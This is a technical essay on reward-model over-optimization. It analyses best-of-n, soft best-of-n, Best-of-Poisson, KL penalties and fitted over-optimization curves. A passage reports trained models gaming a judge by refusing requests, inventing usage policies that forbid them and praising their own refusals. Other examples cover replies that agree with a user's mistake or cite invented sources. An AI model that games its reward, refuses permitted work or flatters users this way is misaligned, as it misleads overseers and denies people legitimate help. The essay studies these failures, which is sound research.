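The best-of-n density ratio, n·F(r)^(n − 1), equals n·exp((n − 1)·ln F(r)). Best-of-n is therefore an exponential tilt of the log rank, ln F(r), with β = 1/(n − 1). Doubling every score, or raising the highest score from 8 to 800, doesn't change which response is selected, because the ranks stay the same.

F(r) is at most 1, so no weight exceeds n. A group with base probability ε therefore gets at most nε of the probability, however badly the reward model overrates it. If the group outscores everything else, its exact share is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the chance that at least one of its members enters the pool. In the earlier three-group example, the tilt at β = 0.5 gave 94% of the probability to a one-in-a-million group overrated by 10, whereas best of 1,000 gives that group 0.1%.

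The cap also limits how fast the reward model's accuracy can fall as n grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures error by how often the reward model misranks two random base outputs, and shows that selection can multiply this error rate by at most n. According to the reward model's scores, the best of 10 outputs beats a fresh base output 10 times out of 11. If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, selection can raise the error rate to at most 10%, so the true win rate is at least 80.9%. At n = 100, the limit on the error rate reaches 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees any win rate.

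Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also provably close to optimal for win rate, in the worst case, among methods that only draw and score base outputs. But a narrow loss and a disastrous one count equally toward win rate, so we can conclude little from this result about rare, extremely bad outputs.

### The divergence formula

The KL divergence is the average log weight under best-of-n:

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln F]

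Under best-of-n, F has density n·F^(n−1) between 0 and 1, which makes the average of ln F equal to −1/n. Hence

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound when the possible outputs are discrete, although earlier papers had commonly treated it as exact for language models. The formula is accurate if n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, because the pool is then unlikely to contain the same output twice.

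With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Another example from the paper has five outputs. The top-scored one has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off near 1.4 nats once the pool reliably contains the best of the four common outputs. It climbs again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear, and eventually reaches 9.2 nats.

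### Rare errors arrive late

The earlier example with one bad output in 100,000 shows how much the cap can help. Ordinary outputs have standard Gaussian true values and correct scores, while the bad ones have a true value of −3 and a score of 8.

| n | Share of bad outputs | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.50 | 3.6 |
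| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.29 | 3.18 | 5.9 |
| 4,000 | 3.9% | 3.79 | 3.36 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.25 | 3.20 | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 6.67 | −0.28 | 10.5 |

With best-of-n, true value peaks at about 3.4, when n is between roughly 3,000 and 5,000. With the exact tilt, it peaks at 0.96, at a divergence of 0.83 nats. Best-of-five has about the same divergence and a higher true value than the tilt's peak.

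Bad outputs are about equally common at the two peaks, at 3.5% for the tilt and 3.9% for best-of-n. The two methods differ mainly in their ordinary outputs, which average 1.1 under the tilt and 3.6 under best-of-n. Outputs with a true value above 3.5 are 23 times as common as bad ones, so they usually enter the pool first. At n = 4,000, best-of-n gives a bad output only 2.6 times the weight of an output that scores 3.5. The tilt at β = 0.91 gives it about 140 times the weight, because its score is 4.5 higher.

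If the bad outputs scored 100 instead of 8, best-of-n would give the same true values as in the table, but the exact tilt's peak would fall from 0.96 to about 0.05.

Best-of-n still fails when n is large enough, because the pool then nearly always contains a bad output. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing a large pool and picking at random from its top-scoring 1/M. This caps the weight near M however large the pool is. With M = 1,000, about 1% of the returned outputs in this example would be bad, and the average true value would stay near 3.3.

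Best-of-n and the tilt converge in some settings. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies long outputs whose reward is an average over many tokens, with n growing exponentially in the output's length. It derives a formula for the per-token divergence between the two, which goes to zero at the matching β. A small group of outputs whose scores are far above all the others does not fit that model.

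Average true value under best-of-n can also change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true value, but the following example contradicts it. Suppose that true value is 1 for the top-scoring one in a million outputs, 0 for the rest of the top 0.1%, 1 for the rest of the top 10%, and 0 for all other outputs. Average true value is 0.10 for the base model, 0.93 at n = 30, 0.01 at n = 10,000 and 1.00 at n = 10 million. The theorem's conclusion holds when true value changes direction at most once as the score rises.

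### Frequent errors of modest size

The cap does not protect against errors that are already common. If a tenth of all outputs are overrated, a cap of n = 10 allows their total probability to reach 1.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the two methods exactly on an invented example with five outputs, whose true values and scores lie between 0 and 1. In one version, the reward model overrates two poor outputs with base probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. True value rises and then falls under both methods, peaking at about 0.67 for the tilt and 0.68 for best-of-n. Best-of-n has almost no advantage here because no output can score far above the rest on such a narrow scale.

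In the other version, the overrated output is the most common one. It makes up half of the base model's outputs and scores 0.90, but it is worthless. The best output has a true value of 0.90, a base probability of 16% and a score of 0.85. Both methods lower the average true value from the start. It falls from 0.31 for the base model to 0.18 with best of two and 0.05 with best of four.

A score difference of 0.05 has very little effect under a weak tilt. At β = 1, it multiplies the odds of the worthless output over the best one by 1.05, and the average true value is still 0.28. Best of four multiplies the same odds by about 6, because it always chooses the highest-scoring candidate, whether the margin is 0.05 or 5. A tilt with the same divergence as best of four, 0.49 nats, gives an average true value of 0.08, so neither method is safe at that strength. But a developer who knows that the reward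 model's small score differences are unreliable can choose a β large enough to make their effect negligible, while best-of-n has no such setting.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n keeps the finite pool but makes selection depend again on the size of the score differences. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method, which selects candidate i with probability exp(r_i/β) divided by the sum of exp(r_j/β) over the pool.

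The pool size n limits which outputs can appear, and β controls how strongly the scores affect the choice among them. The choice is nearly uniform at large β and becomes plain best-of-n as β goes to zero. If β stays fixed while n grows, the distribution of the selected output approaches the exact tilt.

The finite pool truncates the tilt because a candidate's own weight appears in the sum that it is divided by. Let w = exp(r/β)/Z be the factor by which the exact tilt multiplies an output's probability. The paper's closed form implies that soft best-of-n multiplies it by at least

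w / (1 + (w − 1)/n)

and, as with best-of-n, by no more than n. When w is far below n, the lower bound is close to w. When w is far above n, it is close to n, because an output with such a high weight wins nearly every pool it enters and cannot do better than that.

The paper also bounds the distance between the two distributions:

KL(exact tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + χ²/n)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the exact tilt from the base model. A pool much larger than χ² is therefore enough to reproduce the tilt closely. In the example with one bad output in 100,000, χ² is about 85,000 at β = 0.5. At that β, the average true value is −2.62 under the exact tilt but about 1.9 under soft best-of-n with 1,000 candidates, because 99% of the pools contain no bad output.

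For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the exact tilt is centred σ²/β above the mean. The best of n candidates is only about σ·√(2 ln n) above it. The pool therefore contains typical outputs of the tilted distribution only if β is above roughly

σ/√(2 ln n)

With σ = 1, this is 0.33 for 100 candidates, 0.27 for 1,000 and 0.19 for a million. Once β is well below this level, the top candidate gets nearly all the weight, so lowering β further changes little. Matching the exact tilt at β = 0.1 would take about e^50 candidates.

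### When softening helps

Softening the selection does not always improve it. With 1,000 candidates in the same example, plain best-of-n gives a true value of 3.2, and softening to β = 0.5 lowers it to 1.9. The softer rule picks worse ordinary outputs and still selects a bad output whenever the pool contains one. For the ordinary candidates to outweigh a single bad one, β would have to be above about 1.1, which removes most of the benefit of selection. With 100,000 candidates, softening can raise the true value from −0.3 to about 1, but cutting the pool to 4,000 would raise it to 3.4.

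The case for softening is stronger when errors are frequent. Khalaf and colleagues built a reward model that ranked the top 5% of a small language model's replies in reverse order. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n achieved an expected true reward 10% higher than plain best-of-n. They chose β with HedgeTune, their method for tuning it on examples with known true rewards.

Evidence from robotics is more mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tests soft selection among 75 candidate actions in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Some settings raised the rate of safe task completion 8 to 9 percentage points above the original policy's 43.8%. Very soft selection, at β = 2 in the convention used here, lost most of this gain. No single β was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of error.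 The paper calls the mitigation modest.

### A bound on the loss

Aminian and colleagues study the trade-off between sharp and soft selection through regret, the difference in average true value between the best possible outputs and those that soft best-of-n returns. They assume that true values and scores lie between 0 and R and that the top score is R. Let p_r be the base probability of the top-scored outputs and p_v that of the truly best outputs. Their bound is

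regret ≤ √ε_β · (1/√p_r + 1/√p_v) + R·√(2·ln(1 + (1/p_r − 1)/n)) + β·ln(1/p_v)

where

ε_β = β·ln E₀[exp(e²/β)]

The first term in the regret bound comes from reward-model errors. At large β, ε_β is the mean squared error under the base model. As β falls, ε_β rises towards the largest squared error of any output, so sharper selection gives more weight to rare large errors. The middle term comes from the pool being finite. The last comes from choosing at random with a preference for higher rewards, instead of always taking the highest-scoring output, and it disappears as β goes to zero.

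Lowering β therefore increases one term and decreases another. Aminian and colleagues give a condition under which some positive β gives a smaller upper bound on regret than plain best-of-n. Because this compares only upper bounds, the method with the smaller bound could still have higher regret.

The bound is also very loose for long outputs. If the top-scored outputs have a base probability of one in a billion, 1/√p_r is over 30,000. The bound then exceeds R, the largest possible regret, unless √ε_β is below about R/30,000. The bound also never rises with n, so it cannot be used to predict the decline in true reward that large pools often cause.

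Quality fell at large n when a weak reward model was used to select among responses sampled from Olmo-2 1B, a small open language model, with another language model's judgement as the true reward. Soft selection reduced the decline.

They also show that, for rewards between 0 and R, the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model is at most

ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R/β)))

This is close to ln n, the limit set by the pool, when the pool and β are both small, and it approaches R/β, the limit set by the tilt, when the pool is very large.

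### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two parameters to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative, Best-of-Poisson, whose only parameter is the mean μ of a Poisson distribution. The method draws a number from that distribution, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with a pool of that size.

Its weight follows from a short calculation. Let u be an output's rank, the fraction of base outputs that score below it. The winner's rank is below u if the one guaranteed draw and all the Poisson draws rank below u, which has probability u·exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives the weight

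(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u))

which is never more than 1 + μ. Apart from the slowly varying factor 1 + μu, this is an exponential tilt of the rank.

When rewards are uniformly distributed, rank and reward are the same. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that Best-of-Poisson then needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the exact tilt to reach the same average reward. Plain best-of-n needs about 0.02 nats more than the exact tilt for n = 2 and about 0.005 more for n = 10.

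For other reward distributions, Best-of-Poisson still approximates a tilt of the rank, which can differ greatly from a tilt of the score. In the example with one bad output in 100,000, it gives the bad outputs a share of at most about (1 + μ)/100,000, whatever their score. It would be a poor approximation of the KL-penalized optimum for the original scores, although in that example its outputs would be better than the optimum's.

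### Selecting at every step

Sequential Monte Carlo decoding selects among partial outputs, and Khalaf and colleagues liken one such method to soft best-of-n applied over reasoning steps. With n candidates, each round of resampling can multiply a partial output's weight by at most n, so the limit for a complete output after k rounds is n^k.

Suppose an overrated output requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, and partial outputs score highly once they contain the first. The full output has a base probability of one in 10,000, so best of 100 returns it about 1% of the time. If the decoder instead draws 100 candidates for the first step, keeps the best, and draws 100 continuations of it, each unusual step has a 63% chance of appearing among its 100 draws. The decoder then returns the overrated output about 40% of the time.

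Beirami and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for blockwise best-of-n, which generates text in blocks and keeps the best of n candidates for each. The KL divergence is at most (ln n − (n − 1)/n) times the expected number of blocks. With n = 10, the bound is 1.4 nats for a single selection among complete outputs and 28 nats for selection over 20 blocks.

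## Measured over-optimization curves

The examples so far specified the true value of every output, so we could calculate where true value starts to fall. With a real language model, someone has to measure that point, and human judgements are expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early measurement. Its team trained several summarization models against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and human labellers compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

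Gao and colleagues needed far more measurements than human labellers could supply, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They scaled the gold score to have a variance of 1 and shifted it so that the base model averaged 0.

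### Two fitted curves

Gains from a weak tilt grow with the square root of the KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the results well:

- best-of-n: gold gain = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy.

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). It returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak divergence. The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b·ln d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at e times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the peak divergence.

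Best-of-n moves slowly along its curve as the number of candidates grows. With made-up constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 60,000 candidates, the gain is still 1.16. It would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion candidates.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, although this extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

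They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and they say it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes that slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. The proxy score was harder to model than the gold score. It eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly.

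Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. Training on more comparisons also raised gold scores, although proxies of any size hardly beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization because the larger model started from a higher gold score. The gold score still peaked at nearly the same divergence.

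Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also declined at a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Changes to the language model that are unrelated to the reward also increase the divergence. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

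### How far the constants identify the cause

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants in terms of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and a as the regressional effect, the part of the proxy's gain that comes from selecting for noise. They attribute b mostly to the extremal effect, because b shrinks smoothly as the proxy model gets larger, which they interpret as the model becoming more robust.

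As explained earlier, independent Gaussian noise alone could not have caused the fall in the gold score. But "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did not measure noise and extrapolation separately, and it states only an expectation that extremal Goodhart is the main cause. Annotator noise cannot have contributed, because the gold model's labels had none.

One of their results fits the interpretation badly. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every proxy size. At d = 1, a divergence of 1 nat, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a gain of a, so all the proxies gave about the same gold score there. If a reflected how noisy the scores are, one would expect it to be higher for larger proxies.

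The interpretation does lead to a prediction. Suppose developers retrain the reward model on fresh outputs k times, each time after the policy has moved a distance of d/k. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Retraining would then add b·d·ln k to the gain and leave the regressional part unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which repeated rounds of retraining reduced over-optimization, by less each time.

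### Gold scores and real quality

A gold reward model also makes mistakes, as it did in the experiment on the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected.

| Candidates | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
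| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer, the sponge, from the first ten candidates, but picked the pothole from 30,000. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, and gave it the highest score of all the proxy's choices. The curves are smooth only after averaging over many questions, and they leave out any error that the proxy and the gold model share. Gao and colleagues list the difference between gold scores and what people actually want as the main limitation of their work.

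Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that scored without reasoning first showed the familiar pattern, in which the gold score declined while the training score kept rising. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring reached very high gold scores.

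The second result, however, came from models that had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then praise their own refusal. The gold judge wrongly gave these refusals high scores. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gold curve that keeps rising is therefore weak evidence of quality unless people also read the outputs.

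### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied the penalty in separate runs, a larger one acted like early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on hyperparameters.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The theory predicts this, because the exponential tilt has the highest average proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence, and the penalty directs training towards the tilt. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Their training algorithm also limited how far each update could move the policy from its recent versions. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

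Several later experiments are consistent with the main finding. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and saw no improvement in performance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), larger penalties kept a summarization model at lower divergences, but a method that suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable achieved the highest gold score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that keeps the policy to outputs like those the reward model was trained on. Its gold score kept rising at divergences where the score under a KL penalty had already started to fall. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues obtained higher win rates by penalizing large gradients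 instead of divergence. Each of these three papers was written to promote its own method, but together their results suggest that the gold score at a given divergence depends on the direction in which training moves the policy.

A penalty can still prevent the decline by stopping the policy before it gets that far. When Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters at β = 0.005, the gold score levelled off instead of falling, although 41–66% of the final proxy gain was not matched in the gold score. In a single run at β = 0.001, the gold score ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which is consistent with the penalty acting as early stopping.

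### Expanding the tilt in d

The exact tilt also has a curve of true gain against d, and its first two terms follow from the base model's statistics. Write C for Cov₀(v, r), σr² for the variance of the reward, κ for its third central moment, and

D = E₀[(v − E₀[v])·(r − E₀[r])²]

For small t, the true gain and the divergence are

true gain ≈ C·t + D·t²/2

KL ≈ σr²·t²/2 + κ·t³/3

Taking the square root of the second line and solving for t gives

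t ≈ √2·d/σr − 2κ·d²/(3σr⁴)

Substituting this into the first line gives

true gain ≈ (√2·C/σr)·d + (D/σr² − 2C·κ/(3σr⁴))·d²

Choi and colleagues prove this result. It has the same form as the best-of-n fit, with √2·C/σr replacing a and the second coefficient replacing −b. The linear term is the earlier rule for weak tilts.

When v and r are jointly Gaussian, D and κ are both zero, so the quadratic term vanishes and the curve is the straight line found earlier. D is negative when outputs with extreme scores tend to have below-average true value, and this bends the curve downwards. Because D squares the distance from the average score, poor outputs with very low scores also make D negative, even though the tilt never makes them more likely. The κ term is the effect described earlier for skewed noise. With a long upper tail, the same divergence allows less tilt, which reduces the gain whenever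 C is positive.

In the earlier reply-length example, where r = x and v = x − x²/4, the expansion is exact. C and σr are 1, κ is 0 and D is −1/2, so the gain is d·(√2 − d/2). The peak is at d = a/(2b) = √2, a KL divergence of 2 nats, which the tilt reaches at β = 1/2. A reward model that takes a sensible rule too far can therefore produce exactly the form of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

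The expansion fails when errors are rare. In the example where one output in 100,000 has a true value of −3 and a score of 8, the coefficients are about 1.41 and −0.005, which put the peak at about 18,000 nats instead of the actual 0.83. The bad outputs are too rare to affect the low-order averages under the base model, and by the time they matter, the tilt is well beyond the range where two terms are enough.

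Choi and colleagues treat a negative quadratic term as a sign that the gain is levelling off, not as a forecast of decline. They tested the expansion on three datasets with individual human raters' scores as the proxy, and on one of those datasets with GPT-4o's scores instead. Most tests stopped at 0.1 nats, though some went up to 0.2. Adding the quadratic term reduced the average prediction error in the four settings by 34%, 26%, 22% and 6%, although the last improvement could be due to chance. The term was small, typically 1–13% of the predicted gain.

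Best-of-n is an exponential tilt of the log rank, so the same expansion applies with ln F(r) in place of r. But even best-of-two has a divergence of about 0.19 nats, nearly twice the limit that Choi and colleagues set for most of their tests. Gao and colleagues fitted their constants to the whole measured curve, with divergences of up to 10 nats, so there is no reason to expect those constants to equal the coefficients at the start of the curve.

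### How the peak grows with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their constants depend on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad and colleagues propose a rule for how the height of the peak depends on it. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 outputs and found the highest average gold score that the proxy could achieve at any selection strength.

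They then fitted several curves to the peak gold gain as a function of M, the number of comparisons. The table gives each curve's R² (the share of variance explained) for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels.

| Peak gain grows in line with | Best-of-n | Exact tilt on the sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.564 |

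These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range, though statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. Even when noise changed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained around 95% of the variance. Because the experiment increased M only by adding prompts, it cannot separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts.

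More data brings steeply diminishing returns because √(log M) grows so slowly. It is only 40% higher at 300,000 comparisons than at 600, and doubling the 300,000 would raise it by less than 3%.

### The bound behind the rule

Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simplified model. True values are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer learns about the values only through M comparisons, chosen without knowing which responses will be relevant. If the divergence is at most K, then

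true gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The bound combines two limits. One is the limit for any Gaussian quantity, σ·√(2K), which holds even for a perfect reward model. The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other responses, which are average as far as anyone can tell. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, where Z is the largest advantage over the average among the relevant compared responses, or zero if none is better than average. For any t > 0,

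exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(t·Z)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logs and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + t·σ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

The bound is close to the best possible. When K and the number of relevant compared responses are large, a developer who compares every pair among about √(2M) responses can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

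Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be about ln(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one cannot raise the bound. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this gives 8 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with about 8,000 candidates. For Gaussian scores, it corresponds to a β of a quarter of their standard deviation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the recommended K by only 2.3 nats.

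The recommended K is less well supported than the fits. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the fits test how the peak's height depends on M, not whether the peak occurs at the recommended K. The model also contains no over-optimization. Its proxy is the average true value given the comparisons, which is correct on average by construction, so a budget above ln(pM) would bring no further gain but do no harm. The reason to avoid a larger budget comes from measured curves, in which real proxies have systematic errors.

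Wang and colleagues measured how more data affects those errors by comparing the gold gain with the proxy gain under best-of-64, averaged over nine pairings of language model and reward model. With 5,000 training comparisons, 42% of the proxy gain did not appear in the gold score. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. They solve the tilt formula for the reward:

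r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z

The last term is the same for every output, so it cancels when outputs are compared. The language model's probabilities therefore define an implicit reward, and training adjusts them until that reward predicts the annotators' choices.

Direct alignment algorithms still over-optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models of three sizes with three of these algorithms and seven values of β, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Many of the less constrained runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms.

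Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer the logarithmic form.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that no comparison covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The training loss is lowest whenever these two responses have equal implicit rewards. With a uniform base model, a policy can meet this condition by giving each of them half the probability, but it can also do so while putting nearly all the probability on the third response, which nobody judged.

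## When a larger β protects, and when it does not

Raising β shrinks every score difference by the same proportion, whether the difference reflects quality or error. How much protection this gives depends on how common the overrated outputs are and how far the reward model overrates them.

### Rare overrated groups

A larger β works best against rare errors. An overrated group with base probability ε and an undeserved margin M makes up half of all outputs near β* = M/ln(1/ε). Well above that threshold, its share is approximately

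ε·exp(M/β) = ε^(1 − β*/β)

When β is twice the threshold, the group's share of outputs is the square root of ε, so a one-in-a-million group makes up about one output in a thousand. At four times the threshold, it makes up one in 32,000. The share falls exponentially as the tilt strength t = 1/β decreases, dropping tenfold each time t falls by 2.3/M.

To keep the share below a limit s, β must be at least M/ln(s/ε). The table applies this to a one-in-a-million group overrated by 10.

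| Largest acceptable share | Smallest β |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 1.45 |
| 0.01% | 2.17 |
| 0.001% | 4.34 |

A developer rarely knows M or ε, and a mistake about M is much more dangerous than a mistake about ε. If the group were ten times more common than expected, the β needed to hold it to a 1% share would rise only from 1.09 to 1.45. If the developer thought M was 5 when it was 10, they would choose β = 0.54, and the group would make up 99% of the outputs instead of 1%. With heavy-tailed errors, no β is reliably large enough, because some rarer and larger error may have a higher threshold.

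### Noise of known size

Independent noise increases KL divergence without improving quality. If that divergence is itself undesirable, so that the goal is to maximize true value minus β times KL, the best tilt is weaker with noise than without it.

A policy that sees only the score can do no better than treat each output as worth its expected true value given that score. By the regressional identity, this rises by σv²/(σv² + σe²) for each unit of score when v and e are independent Gaussians. Tilting by the expected true value at β is therefore the same as tilting by the raw score at

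β·(1 + σe²/σv²)

With σv = 1, σe = 2 and an intended β of 1, the corrected β is 5. The true gain is then 0.2 and the divergence 0.1 nats, so the objective is 0.1, compared with −1.5 without the correction and 0.5 with a perfect reward model. No other policy based on the score does better, but the correction cannot recover the information lost to noise.

If the error has covariance c with true value, the multiplier becomes (σv² + σe² + 2c)/(σv² + c). With the same standard deviations, a correlation of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 3.5. At a correlation of −0.5, the tilt does not raise true value and the multiplier is infinite, so the best policy does not use the score.

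A single β also fails when the reward model is more reliable on some outputs than on others. Suppose the error spread is 0.5 for familiar replies and 2 for unfamiliar ones, and true value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes. The multipliers are then 1.25 and 5, so an intended β of 1 becomes 1.25 for familiar replies and 5 for unfamiliar ones. Tilting each reply by its expected true value would raise the weight of familiar replies relative to unfamiliar ones by a factor of 1.35, because good familiar replies are easier to identify. But tilting by the raw score at a common β always favors the class with the larger errors. At β = 1.25, it favors unfamiliar replies by a factor of 3.3, and a larger β moves that factor toward 1 but never below it.

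### Harmful outputs that are already common

As β grows without limit, the tilted model approaches the base model, including its faults. Suppose 10% of the base model's replies to a prompt cite a nonexistent source. The table shows how common these replies are after the tilt if the reward model scores them 1 higher or 1 lower than the others.

| β | Invented sources score 1 higher | Invented sources score 1 lower |
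|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 23% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 12% | 8.3% |
| Very large | 10% | 10% |

A larger β lowers the rate in the middle column, but no β brings it below 10%. In the last column, the reward model penalizes the fault, so a larger β raises the rate.

Whether raising or lowering β helps can also depend on its starting value. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, replies of one kind always score 1, while replies of the other kind usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose the first kind agrees with a user's mistake and makes up 20% of the base model's replies. The second kind corrects the mistake, and 1% of these corrections score 3 while the rest score 0. At β = 1, agreement rises to 36%. At β = 1/3, it falls to 6% because the few high-scoring corrections now make up most replies. Raising β from 1/3 to 1 as a precaution would therefore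 make agreement six times as common.

### When the scale of the reward changes

Whether a given β protects depends on the scale of the scores. At β = 1.5, the one-in-a-million group overrated by 10 makes up 0.08% of outputs. If a retrained reward model returns scores twice as large, the group makes up 38% at the same β.

Such a change can happen without anyone rescaling the scores on purpose. The Bradley-Terry model expresses reward in units of annotator noise, so more consistent annotators produce larger score differences for the same difference in quality. If annotators used to prefer the better of two replies 73% of the time and a more careful group prefers it 95% of the time, the fitted difference rises from about 1 to about 3. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes the same point about a direct alignment method. That method depends on the KL coefficient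 divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and this ratio has a definite meaning only when the developer fixes how reward is normalized.

### Repeated tilting

Some training methods periodically replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current model. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/β). After k rounds the result is

π0(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to one

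which is a single tilt of the base model at β/k. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, call this accumulated tilting and link it to reward hacking in image generators.

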